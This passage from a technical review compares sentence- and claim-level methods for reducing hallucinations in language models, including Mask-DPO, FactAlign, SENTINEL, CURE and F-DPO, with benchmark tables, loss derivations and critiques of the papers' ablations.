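Several other decisions in building the training data changed the score more than the mask did. All scores in the table come from ANAH-v2 on the 177 test questions.

| What changed | Worse setting | Better setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | none: 68.44% | masked: 77.53% | 9.1 |
| Annotator that ranks the responses (no mask in either run) | FActScore: 56.83% | ANAH-v2: 68.44% | 11.6 |
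| Temperature for sampling training responses | 0.25: 65.30% | 0.8: 77.53% | 12.2 |
| Model that writes the training responses | InternLM2-7B: 59.43% | Llama itself: 77.53% | 18.1 |
| Prompt for the preferred responses | with reference document: 39.43% | question only: 77.53% | 38.1 |

The lower score in the annotator row is for FactTune, which Gu and colleagues applied to the same starting model. Both runs used ordinary DPO, and Gu and colleagues say the main difference between them was the annotator. ANAH-v2 also scored the results, which could favour the run trained on pairs it had ranked. But that run also had the higher FActScore, at 23.43% against 22.67%, which the researchers take as evidence against reward hacking (learning to exploit an annotator's mistakes). The gap is under one point, though, and it reverses if one pools the claims, with FactTune at 24.4%. FactTune's answers also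 contained more true sentences than Mask-DPO's (657 against 548) and more supported claims (7.45 against 5.90 per response), so ordinary DPO can also increase the amount of true content.

The temperature results were 65.3% at 0.25, 68.0% at 0.5, 76.0% at 0.75, 77.5% at 0.8 and 74.2% at 1.0. At low temperatures the 32 responses are more alike, so the best and worst differ less. At a temperature of zero they were too similar to form pairs. With responses sampled at 0.25, a model trained with the mask did worse than one trained without it on responses sampled at 0.8.

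Training Llama on responses generated by InternLM2-7B still improved on its original 49.2%, but by much less than training it on its own responses. This supports the usual practice of on-policy sampling.

The last row shows that a model can become less factual even when training raises the probability of sentences the annotator judged true and lowers the probability of those it judged false, as every masked run did. Llama wrote all the responses in that experiment, but it could read the reference document while writing the candidates for the preferred ones. After training, its precision was lower than the untrained model's by both measures, and its answers were more than twice as long. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar drop with ordinary DPO and blamed unfamiliar facts in the preferred responses. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the drop here.

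The researchers also compared Mask-DPO with three other variants of DPO on the same starting model:

| Method | True sentences | False sentences | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | 593 | 291 | 67.08% |
| TDPO | 703.6 | 284 | 70.95% |
| SePO | 254 | 611.4 | 58.45% |
| Mask-DPO | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% |

DPO-Positive, which penalises any fall in the preferred response's probability, did no better than ordinary DPO. This result doesn't rule out likelihood displacement as a problem, because DPO-Positive also keeps the preferred response's false sentences probable. TDPO, which limits how far the model's predictions may move at each token, scored 2.5 points higher than DPO.

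SePO trains only on selected tokens, using a separate model to estimate which ones matter. Its sentence counts give a share of 29%, half the reported 58.45%, and swapping the two counts gives 71%, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. Even with correct numbers, the comparison would be weak because the estimating model was used as SePO's developers supplied it, without training on these questions. Gu and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason for the poor result.

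The Mask-DPO experiments also included a model trained on preference data built from the same training questions with the FLAME recipe. It scored 62.96%, lower than the paper's own run of ordinary DPO. Mask-DPO's advantage does not depend on starting from a model that already follows instructions. Supervised fine-tuning of the base Llama-3.1-8B on the preferred responses, followed by Mask-DPO, gave 76.67%.

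### Side effects and acknowledged limits

Factuality training can damage other abilities, so Gu and colleagues ran five standard tests before and after:

| Test | Before | After Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.91 | 86.20 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 52.72 | 47.68 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.77 | 31.82 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.73 | 68.29 |
| MBPP (programming) | 71.21 | 70.04 |

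Mask-DPO describes the effects as marginal. This is fair for HumanEval, where the model solved four fewer of the 164 problems, but less so for MATH, where it lost five points.

The Mask-DPO paper checks writing quality by measuring how predictable the answers are to GPT-2, a small and much older language model. Average perplexity fell from 44.2 to 34.9, meaning that the text became more predictable, and the paper concludes that quality didn't suffer and may even have improved. But vague or formulaic text is also predictable, and the one example the paper prints is consistent with that explanation. After training, the answer about the hei-tiki has fewer errors, but it introduces a list with "some key facts" and ends with a hope that it has helped. It also claims that the pendant's exact purpose is poorly documented, although the reference document describes the pendant as a fertility symbol.

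Mask-DPO acknowledges that its improvement is "somewhat exaggerated" because the same annotator, ANAH-v2, both builds the training pairs and scores the results. It also accepts that FActScore's agreement does not fully exclude reward hacking. Its other stated limitations are that the experiments used only two datasets and two starting models, both of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and that sentences are too coarse a unit. The researchers expect better results from labels on clauses or phrases but know of no suitable annotator. The loss would work with labels on spans of any length.

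### More topics or more questions

The 8,046 training questions cover 2,682 topics, with three questions on each. Gu and colleagues trained masked models on parts of this set, cutting either the number of topics or the number of questions per topic:

| Share of the data | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 65.04% | 69.03% |
| Two thirds | 71.56% | 73.03% |
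| All | 77.53% | 77.53% |

Mask-DPO concludes that adding topics helps more than adding questions. The evidence for this is the comparison between models trained on equal amounts of data. One question on every topic beats three questions on a third of the topics by 4 points. At two thirds of the data, the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points. The paper also cites the gains from each addition: about 6 points for each additional third of the topics, but only 4 to 4.5 for each additional question per topic. That difference is not separate evidence, because both series end at the same model and the one that starts lower has to rise faster.

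Neither series levels off, so more data would probably have helped further. Mask-DPO trained on just one question per topic matched ordinary DPO trained on the full set (69.0% against 68.4%).

Repeating the experiment without the mask would have tested the averaging objection. The mask's advantage should shrink as the dataset grows if wrong updates mostly cancel out, and persist if they don't.

### The knowledge-graph hypothesis

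The topics in the test were not in the training set, so the improvement had to carry over from other topics. Gu and colleagues propose an explanation. They suppose that each model stores topics in a kind of graph, with related topics close together. A hallucination happens when the model starts writing about topic $v$ and slips into facts that belong to a neighbouring topic $u$, such as giving Niels Bohr the year of Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize. Their hypothesis is that such slips are more likely when the two topics are close:

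$$P(\text{slip from } v \text{ to } u) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{D(\phi(u), \phi(v))}$$

Here $\phi$ turns a topic into a list of numbers and $D$ is the distance between two such lists. A further assumption is that confusions between two topics are about equally likely in both directions. Training that stops the model from confusing Bohr with Einstein should then make it less likely to confuse Einstein with Bohr, even if no training question mentions Einstein.

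If this is right, training on topics close to those in the test should help more than training on distant ones. To check, the researchers took each topic's embedding from the model's last hidden layer and assigned every training topic to the nearest test topic. They divided each of the resulting clusters into a near group and a far group, merged the groups across clusters, and trained one model on each. They repeated this with embeddings from other models and with random groups. For Llama the scores were:

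| Source of the topic embeddings | Far group | Near group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 68.94% | 73.43% |
| InternLM2-7B | 68.97% | 69.19% |
| OpenAI's embedding model | 71.32% | 72.17% |
| None (random groups) | 70.60% | 71.11% |

The near group did better each time, but the gap was large only with Llama's own embeddings. When InternLM2-7B was trained, the largest gap again came from the model's own embeddings, but it was only 2.4 points. Gu and colleagues conclude from this that the structure differs between models. Grouping by question instead of topic gave a gap of just 0.2 points, and they take this to mean that the structure is organised by topic.

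The table also shows roughly how noisy the scores are. The two InternLM2 groups together contain the same topics as the two random groups, yet both scored at least 1.4 points lower than either random group. Given that much variation, the 4.5-point gap for Llama is fairly convincing, but the 2.4-point gap for InternLM2 might be chance.

This result can be explained without a graph of knowledge. Training on one text tends to affect another more when their hidden embeddings are similar. Distances in the model's own last layer should therefore predict which topics benefit, whether the training corrects confused facts or just makes the model more careful about a type of topic. Distances in another model's embeddings would predict this less well.

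The researchers also measured the average distance between each topic's vector and the vectors of the entities mentioned in the responses, using 200 training pairs. After training, entities from preferred responses were 1.97 closer to the topic, and those from rejected responses were 4.09 further away. The size of these shifts is hard to judge because the researchers don't give the original distances. Since the model was trained on these same pairs, one would also expect such a shift even if the training didn't generalise to new topics.

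### Does a higher share of true sentences mean changed knowledge?

Gu and colleagues also argue that the training changes the knowledge stored in the model, as well as which of its possible answers it tends to give. To test this, they sample many answers to each question and keep only the one with the highest share of true sentences. If training only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should match the trained one given enough samples. They cite Havrilla and colleagues (2024), who saw this happen in mathematical reasoning.

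| Answers sampled per question | Untrained | Mask-DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.79% | 70.67% | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.38% | 89.80% | 16.4 |
| 64 | 76.93% | 92.81% | 15.9 |
| 256 | 80.98% | 94.09% | 13.1 |

The Mask-DPO paper reports that the gap between the trained and untrained models doesn't gradually close, but it shrinks from 22.9 points with one answer to 13.1 with 256. Part of the narrowing could be a ceiling effect, since the trained model is approaching 100%. The trained model's relative advantage grows when measured by the share of false sentences. The untrained model's share is 1.8 times as high with one answer and 3.2 times as high with 256.

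Even a lasting gap would not prove that the model's knowledge has changed. ANAH-v2 picks the best answer by its share of true sentences, so a short, cautious answer can beat a detailed one with a single mistake. If training makes cautious answers more common, the best of 256 answers will improve too. The untrained model's best of 16 answers also scores higher than a single answer from the trained model, so the untrained model could already produce answers with much of the accuracy that training adds.

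The claim counts suggest that the main change was omission. If the model had replaced wrong details with right ones, the number of supported claims should have risen. On the 177 test questions, unsupported claims fell by 2.7 per answer while supported claims stayed level, and in the biographies both fell. Training also could not have directly taught the model facts about the test topics, because training did not cover them. The model may have become better at recalling what it already knew, or better at avoiding subjects where it was likely to be wrong, and either could explain the higher share of true sentences.

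Short questions with one correct answer would help to show whether the model recalls facts more accurately or only leaves out doubtful details. If it has to name a birth year and can't decline, any improvement must come from choosing the right year more often. Gu and colleagues didn't run such a test. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* does use short questions, but Mask-DPO isn't among its five methods.

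## Other ways to train on sentence or claim labels

Mask-DPO uses sentence labels only to choose which sentences to leave out of the loss. Other researchers have turned such labels into rewards, trained on each labelled sentence separately, or built preference pairs from alternative next sentences. These designs differ most clearly in how they treat a true sentence that follows a false one.

### A reward at the end of each sentence

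Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, brought sentence labels into reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this kind of training. Normally, the reward model's single score for a response counts as the reward for the last token, and every earlier token has a reward of zero. Wu and colleagues trained three reward models, one for each type of error, and placed rewards throughout the response. The reward for token $t$ was

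$$r_t = \sum_{k} w_k \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[t = T^k_j]\; R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, $T^k_j$ is the position of that segment's last token, and $w_k$ is a weight the engineer picks. The second part is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward model for factual errors scored whole sentences, the one for irrelevance and repetition scored parts of sentences, and the one for missing information scored the entire answer. Wu and colleagues chose the sentence as the unit for factual errors because their annotators seldom marked exactly the same words but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained an error.

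They illustrate the scheme with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model first answers that water takes longer to boil there, which is false. It then gives the reason that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. A single reward for the whole answer is −0.35. Sentence-level factuality rewards are −0.5 for the first sentence and +0.5 for the second.

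PPO does not apply these rewards directly. It also trains a value model $V$, which predicts how much reward is still to come, and then estimates how much better or worse than predicted things went from token $t$ onwards:

$$A_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\big[r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big]$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ make later rewards count for less. PPO raises a token's probability if $A_t$ is positive and lowers it if $A_t$ is negative. Since the sum starts at $t$, the true sentence is not penalised by the −0.5 for the false sentence before it, though the false sentence gets discounted credit for the true sentence's +0.5. If the only reward comes at the end, locating the error depends entirely on the value model's estimates.

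The cleanest test of reward placement in the paper concerns toxicity rather than truth. GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to produce offensive text, writing up to 48 tokens. In one version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text, as measured by an automatic scorer. In the other, each sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. These differences add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in when the reward arrives. The researchers drew four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the worst one:

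| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.192 | 9.6 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.8 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.8 |

Training with sentence rewards also took fewer steps. This is direct evidence that marking where an error is can help even if the total reward is unchanged. But offensive words are easier to locate than false statements, and the texts were only a sentence or two long.

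To study factual errors, Wu and colleagues trained T5-large to answer questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked every error in some answers. To provide preference data for a comparison model, they ranked four answers to the same question without marking errors. Both tasks took about six minutes per question. The model trained with three detailed rewards made fewer errors of every type than the one trained on preferences, in both human and automatic evaluation. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the factuality reward was placed, because the detailed version also separated the types of error and learned from marked errors rather than rankings.

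In PPO, the model generates new responses throughout training, so a reward model must label sentences that no person has checked. Mask-DPO labels its sentences before training starts. Most later work on factual text avoids running a reward model during training, in some cases by applying the labels directly to stored sentences.

### A label for each sentence, without pairs

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) trains on sentence labels with a sentence-level version of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation). Ordinary KTO trains on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. It compares each response's log-ratio with a reference point $z_0$, the average distance between the trained model and the reference model. Training moves the log-ratios of desirable responses above $z_0$ and those of undesirable responses below it.

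FactAlign's sentence-level loss, fKTO, does the same for each sentence, with the prompt and the earlier sentences as context. Leaving out the constants that weight the two kinds of label, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - v(s_i)\big)\Big], \qquad v(s_i) = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta_f[\rho(s_i) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } s_i \text{ counts as true}\\[2pt] \sigma\big(\beta_f[z_0 - \rho(s_i)]\big) & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

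GPT-3.5 splits each sentence into claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. The threshold is 1.0, meaning that a sentence counts as true only if Wikipedia supports all its claims. (The printed formula requires the share of supported claims to exceed the threshold, which is impossible at 1.0, but the text makes the intention clear.)

The derivative of this loss with respect to a true sentence's log-ratio is

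$$-\frac{\beta_f}{N}\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u), \qquad u = \beta_f[\rho(s_i) - z_0]$$

The derivative of fKTO's loss with respect to a true sentence's log-ratio is always negative, so gradient descent always raises that log-ratio. The derivative does not depend on the quality of the rest of the response. In the worked pair of ten-sentence responses, fKTO raises the log-ratios of all 12 true sentences, including the four in the rejected response that masking would leave alone, and lowers those of all eight false ones. fKTO is a form of sign reversal, so wrong labels do more damage than under masking.

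The strict threshold also penalises correct details that share a sentence with an error, such as one wrong date. Suppose that each sentence has four claims and that each claim has a 78% chance of being supported, independently of the others. Only 37% of sentences would then count as true, and just over half of the supported claims would be in sentences that training pushes down. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the problem smaller.

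Huang and Chen also keep ordinary KTO for whole responses, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}}$$

The response-level part can work against the sentence labels. A response is desirable if its f1@100 exceeds 0.75. This score combines precision with recall, where recall reaches its maximum at 100 claims, so a short response can be undesirable even if everything in it is true. With the published settings ($\beta = 0.1$ for responses, $\beta_f = 0.5$ for sentences), and assuming equal label weights, the two parts add up to these pushes at the start of training:

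| Sentence | Response of 10 sentences | Response of 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| True, desirable response | +0.050 | +0.038 |
| False, desirable response | 0 | +0.013 |
| True, undesirable response | 0 | −0.013 |
| False, undesirable response | −0.050 | −0.038 |

In a ten-sentence response, FactAlign's response-level and sentence-level parts cancel on exactly the sentences that masking would remove, so FactAlign initially behaves like a mask. In longer responses the response-level part is stronger, so training slightly lowers the probability of a true sentence in an undesirable response. The complete method therefore does not raise the probability of every true sentence, although fKTO alone does.

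Huang and Chen trained three small models and tested them on LongFact, a set of prompts for detailed information about specific subjects such as people, events or companies. The number of unsupported claims in the table is a rough estimate from the published averages.

| | f1@100 | Precision | Claims per response | Unsupported claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | 61.7 | 77.4% | 66.8 | 15 |
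| with FactAlign | 86.5 | 79.6% | 135.1 | 28 |
| Phi3-Mini | 66.9 | 74.4% | 81.5 | 21 |
| with FactAlign | 82.3 | 78.3% | 106.7 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 | 71.9% | 121.5 | 34 |
| with FactAlign | 87.3 | 78.5% | 132.6 | 29 |

Gemma's large gain comes almost entirely from length. If the original model had written 135 claims at its old precision, its f1@100 would have been about 87. FactAlign doubled the number of claims and nearly doubled the number of unsupported ones. Llama's result is better evidence of improved factuality, because supported claims rose while unsupported ones fell. On biographies, Llama's FActScore rose from 55.0 to 62.8, with slightly more claims per biography. These are the developers' own figures, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* later attempted to reproduce them.

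The main results combine the effect of sentence labels with that of the rest of the method, including three rounds in which the model writes new responses for training. To isolate the labels' effect, Huang and Chen removed fKTO from a single round of training on Gemma-2B. The f1@100 fell from 77.1 to 73.1 and precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. These scores imply that both models wrote roughly 100 claims per response, about 21 of them unsupported with fKTO and 27 without it. So the sentence-level part seems to have improved accuracy without changing the length much.

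The ablation has weaknesses, however. Raising or lowering the threshold for desirable responses by 0.1 also lowered f1@100 by about three points, so the four-point drop from removing fKTO could partly reflect less careful tuning of the version without it. Removing fKTO also reduces the total weight on factuality relative to the general instruction data that Huang and Chen mixed in. A run with shuffled sentence labels would have kept that weight the same. Huang and Chen also report that fKTO occasionally made training unstable, which they attribute to the small share of examples that carry sentence labels.

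New responses mattered more than the sentence loss. Going from one round to three raised f1@100 by nine points but precision by only one. Without the general instruction data, the model scored slightly below its starting point, often because it repeated itself.

### Two continuations of the same text

FactAlign compares each sentence with a fixed reference point. Step-DPO and SENTINEL compare it with an alternative sentence that follows the same text, and this shared text cancels out of the DPO loss.

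Lai and colleagues (2024) developed Step-DPO for mathematics. According to *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), they argued that DPO does poorly on long problems because it rejects entire solutions, which can penalise the correct steps before the first mistake. Step-DPO therefore trains only on the first incorrect step and a correct alternative to it. It ignores everything after the mistake, which makes sense in mathematics because later steps usually build on the wrong result. *Full-Step-DPO* instead gives every step a reward from a separate model.

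SENTINEL, the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, does something similar for models that describe images. It builds the training pairs one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description.
2. A parser extracts the objects that each candidate mentions, and two object detectors look for them in the image.
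3. A candidate is false if both detectors agree that one of its objects is missing, and true if both find all its objects. Objects on which the detectors disagree don't count.
4. A true candidate and a false one form a pair. The true one then becomes part of the description, and the process starts again from the longer text.

The method works forwards from clean text because early errors seem to cause later ones. In 300 descriptions, invented objects became more common as the text went on, until the last tenth, where the model tends to sum up the mood of the scene. The model might just name the obvious objects first and then run out, so the researchers replaced only the second sentence with one free of invented objects and let the model continue. The later sentences then contained fewer invented objects and more real ones. Because the researchers changed the text and kept the image fixed,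 this is much stronger evidence than the trend that early errors cause later ones.

The main experiments used LLaVA-v1.5, an open model from 2023, and trained its 7-billion-parameter version on 8,600 pairs. The Object HalBench and AMBER benchmarks count invented objects in image descriptions. The table also includes variants that change how the training data is built.

| Training of the 7B model | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | Object HalBench: invented share of mentions | AMBER: descriptions with an invented object |
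|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 28.0% | 35.5% |
| SENTINEL, context free of invented objects | 4.3% | 2.6% | 14.6% |
| The same, context as the model would write it | 8.6% | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| The same, context with invented objects | 14.3% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| DPO on whole descriptions | 10.1% | 5.5% | not reported |

The 13-billion-parameter version improved from 46.0% to 3.3% on the first measure and from 31.9% to 11.7% on the last. Scores on general visual question answering stayed level or rose slightly. GPT-4o-mini rated the descriptions' level of detail at 8.2 out of 10 before training and 8.3 after, which suggests they didn't become vaguer.

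The DPO comparison in the last row bears on the main argument about wrong pushes, though the researchers use it for a different purpose. Both runs used 8,600 pairs. For the DPO run, they built preferred descriptions in which no sentence had an invented object, and rejected descriptions in which every sentence had one. These pairs contain no wrong pushes at the sentence level, so a mask would have nothing to remove. DPO still left more than twice as many descriptions with an invented object as SENTINEL did, so next-sentence pairs must have some other advantage. The researchers suggest that whole descriptions differ so much that the log-probabilities swing widely and training becomes less stable. The shared context could also help by making the comparison more precise.

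They object to Mask-DPO because of the results in the three rows that vary the context. In all three, the context is excluded from the loss, just as masked sentences are, yet the share of descriptions with an invented object ranges from 4.3% to 14.3%. They conclude that a method that masks false sentences but keeps them as context does not account for how that context affects learning.

The ablation shows that text outside the loss can matter a lot. But the comparison has no Mask-DPO run, so it can't show how much masking loses. Even the worst context left the model far better than before training. Mask-DPO's contexts contain the model's own mix of true and false sentences, so the middle row is the closest match. The differences are also much smaller on AMBER. Ordinary DPO keeps the same false sentences as context and also trains on them, so the objection is no reason to prefer DPO to masking.

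Clean context may also help partly because the trained model rarely makes mistakes in its descriptions, so when it writes, it usually continues from error-free text, as it did in training. A text model that still gets a fifth of its sentences wrong will often continue from text that contains an error, and might benefit from some training on such text.

In one ablation, the share of descriptions with an invented object was 4.3% when the researchers ignored disputed objects, 8.3% when they counted them as invented, and 10.3% when they counted them as real. Mask-DPO treats sentences as false if its reference document can't verify them, so it might also benefit from a third group that the loss ignores. In another ablation, the researchers took pairs only from the first error in each description, without extending the text further, and the share with an invented object rose from 4.3% to just 5.3%.

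Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, built pairs the same way but changed the images. They masked out a prominent object, such as the sink in a bathroom, and kept the image if the model still mentioned the object in at least half of ten descriptions. The model then wrote two descriptions with the same beginning. The next sentence is accurate in the preferred version and mentions an invented object in the rejected one. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA trained on these pairs scored 4.0% on the first Object HalBench measure. SENTINEL scored 5.5% in the same tests, worse than the 4.3% its developers had reported, so differences in evaluation could account for most of HII-DPO's apparent advantage.

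The methods differ more on a new benchmark of such altered images. The untrained model mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions, and in 38.8% after SENTINEL. Yang and colleagues reduced the rate to 18.8%, but they had trained on images of the same kind. SENTINEL's reduction of more than 90% on Object HalBench does not carry over to cases where the scene strongly suggests an object that isn't there.

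Image descriptions suit this design especially well because true alternatives are easy to find. If a model can't make out what is on a shelf, it can describe the table instead, and detectors can check the description without a reference text. A model writing a biography has less freedom to choose what to describe, and checking its claims requires a source that covers whatever it writes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much next-sentence pairs would improve factual text.

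### Rewards on the tokens of claims

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, return to reinforcement learning, but with a model that lists its claims itself. Their system, CURE, first reasons about a question and then writes out separate claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The final answer uses only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8. In the last stage of training, a response with $N$ claims earns the reward

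$$r(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \varepsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim, set at 0.6. If the response breaks the required format, or its claims are off-topic, impossible to check or inconsistent with the reasoning, the reward is −1.

Without the per-claim penalty $\varepsilon$, a correct claim would add 1 to the reward and a false claim would subtract nothing, so the model could raise its reward by listing as many claims as possible. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, a correct claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6. Including a claim with probability $p$ of being correct changes the expected reward by $p - \varepsilon$, so it raises the expected reward only if $p$ exceeds 60%. With a penalty of 1.0, even a claim certain to be correct would add nothing, and Liu and Wang found that such a high penalty made the model too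 cautious and reduced recall.

This reward handles length better than factual precision does. If the earlier biography, with 20 true claims and 10 false ones, kept only four of the true claims, its precision would be perfect but its reward would fall from 2.0 to 1.6. Removing only the ten false claims would raise the reward to 8.0. Oddly, a well-formed answer whose only claims are three false ones earns −1.8, which is worse than the −1 penalty for a broken format.

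Liu and Wang apply this reward only to the tokens that state claims, and mask the tokens that express confidence. The mask depends on the kind of text, not on whether the claim is true. They train with GRPO, so all the claims in an answer share the same credit or blame. If we treat each sentence in the worked pair as a claim, the answer with eight true and two false claims gets a reward of +2.0, and the one with four true and six false gets −2.0. If these were the only two answers, GRPO would raise the probability of every claim in the first, including the two false ones, and lower the probability of every claim in the second, including the four true ones. DPO makes the same errors on this pair, even though the reward here is a sum of claim labels.

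Liu and Wang encountered this weakness in an earlier stage, which trains the confidence scores. They measured how often the model gives a correct claim a higher confidence than a false one, where guessing would score 0.5. Training with GRPO left this measure at about 0.60. They suspected that the claims varied so much between answers that the reward was a weak signal about the confidence scores. So they used DPO on pairs with identical claims, in which only the confidence scores and the reasoning about them differed, and the measure rose to 0.65. As with SENTINEL, holding the rest of the text fixed helped.

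For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of correct claims on three benchmarks rose as follows:

| After which stage | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on format and relevance | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| Training on confidence | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| Rewards on claim tokens | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

The claim rewards add between 0.4 and 1.9 points, much less than the earlier confidence training did. Better confidence scores let the system drop more false claims from its answers, which probably explains most of the gain from that training. CURE is therefore mainly evidence that it helps to know which claims to leave out. CURE also has no run that applies the same reward to all tokens, so its stages don't separate the effect of the mask from that of the reward.

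### A true sentence after a false one

In the answer about boiling water, the first sentence was false and the second stated a true fact. The methods treat that second sentence in very different ways:

| Method | Direct push on the true sentence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Up if the response is preferred, down if it is rejected |
| Mask-DPO | Up if the response is preferred, none if it is rejected |
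| PPO with sentence rewards | Up if the rewards from there on beat the value model's prediction |
| FactAlign | Up from the sentence-level loss, up or down from the response-level loss |
| SENTINEL and Step-DPO | None, because training never continues from a false sentence |
| CURE | Up or down with all the other claims in the response |

Making the second sentence more likely may not be desirable here. It presents its fact as the reason water takes longer to boil, when the fact explains why water boils sooner. A checker that looks up only the fact will label the sentence true, and training would then make the model more likely to defend a false answer with a correct fact. If the second sentence instead corrected the first, making it more likely would be useful, but a method that only continues from clean text could not do this.

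The push also acts on the probability of the true sentence given the false one before it. If training stops the model from writing the false sentence, that probability hardly matters, except through its effect on similar sentences elsewhere. It is better to train on true sentences that follow only true ones.

Mask-DPO could adopt SENTINEL's approach by masking everything after the first false sentence in each response, but this would leave much less text to train on. In the pair of ten-sentence responses, ordinary masking trains on 14 sentences, the eight true ones in the preferred response and the six false ones in the rejected response. The stricter mask would keep only one of those false sentences and, if the false sentences in the preferred response are in random positions, on average fewer than three of the true ones, for a total of about four.

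## Methods that do without sentence labels

Sentence labels are expensive, and the strictest ways of using them leave little text to train on. Some researchers instead keep one judgement per response and either try to improve the preference pairs or sample new responses throughout training. Others weight individual tokens using the model's own gradients, which requires no fact-checker.

### Correcting the pairs

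F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, starts from general preference data, where judges may have preferred a response because it was fluent or confident. Asked for the capital of Australia, for instance, they may prefer a confident answer naming Sydney to a bare "Canberra". GPT-4o-mini gives each response one label $h$, which is 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated. If only the preferred response has label 1, F-DPO swaps the two responses. It then minimises

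$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred response is factual and 0 if both responses have the same label, in which case the loss is ordinary DPO. The main experiments use $\lambda = 100$.

The extra term changes the coefficient on every sentence from $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ to $\beta\,\sigma(\beta\lambda\,\Delta h - m)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this doubles the coefficient at the start of training, from 0.05 to 0.10. The effect is larger later in training. At a margin of 5, ordinary DPO has almost stopped training on the pair, with a coefficient of 0.0007, while F-DPO's coefficient is still 0.099.

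The researchers trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some containing false responses that a language model made by inserting errors into correct ones. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10, and the table gives the share that scored below 5:

| Model | Untrained | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
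| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

DPO on the original preferences made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO gave more factual results than DPO for all seven, although Gemma-2-2B was still less factual than before training. A single model both labelled the training data and scored the results, which may inflate the gains, but its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample (0.8).

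For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone reduced DPO's 8.0% to 3.6%, the extra term alone reduced it to 3.2%, and both together to 0.8%. The extra term may work without swaps because $\Delta h$ is then −1 for a misordered pair. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, with beta at 0.1, the coefficient for such a pair starts at about 0.000005, so the pair practically drops out of training. (The paper prints identical results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B in this ablation, so one of those rows may be a copying error.)

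F-DPO doesn't help with the worked pair, in which eight of the ten sentences in the preferred response are true and four of the ten in the rejected response are. Both responses contain errors, so under strict labelling both get label 1, and the loss still pushes six of the 20 sentences the wrong way. If the original judge had preferred the response with only four true sentences, F-DPO wouldn't swap the pair, and the loss would push 14 sentences the wrong way.

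Where the extra term applies, it can prolong the push against true sentences. Suppose the preferred response has ten true sentences and the rejected one has nine true sentences and one false one. The pair is ordered correctly, but training pushes down the nine true sentences in the rejected response, and F-DPO keeps doing so at nearly full strength long after ordinary DPO's push would have weakened. Inserting errors into correct responses probably creates many pairs like this.

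F-DPO therefore mainly corrects preference data that was labelled without regard to truth. FactTune and Mask-DPO already use a fact-checker to choose the preferred response, so F-DPO would rarely need to swap the preferred and rejected responses. Their long responses also usually contain at least one error, so F-DPO would be the same as DPO on most of their pairs.

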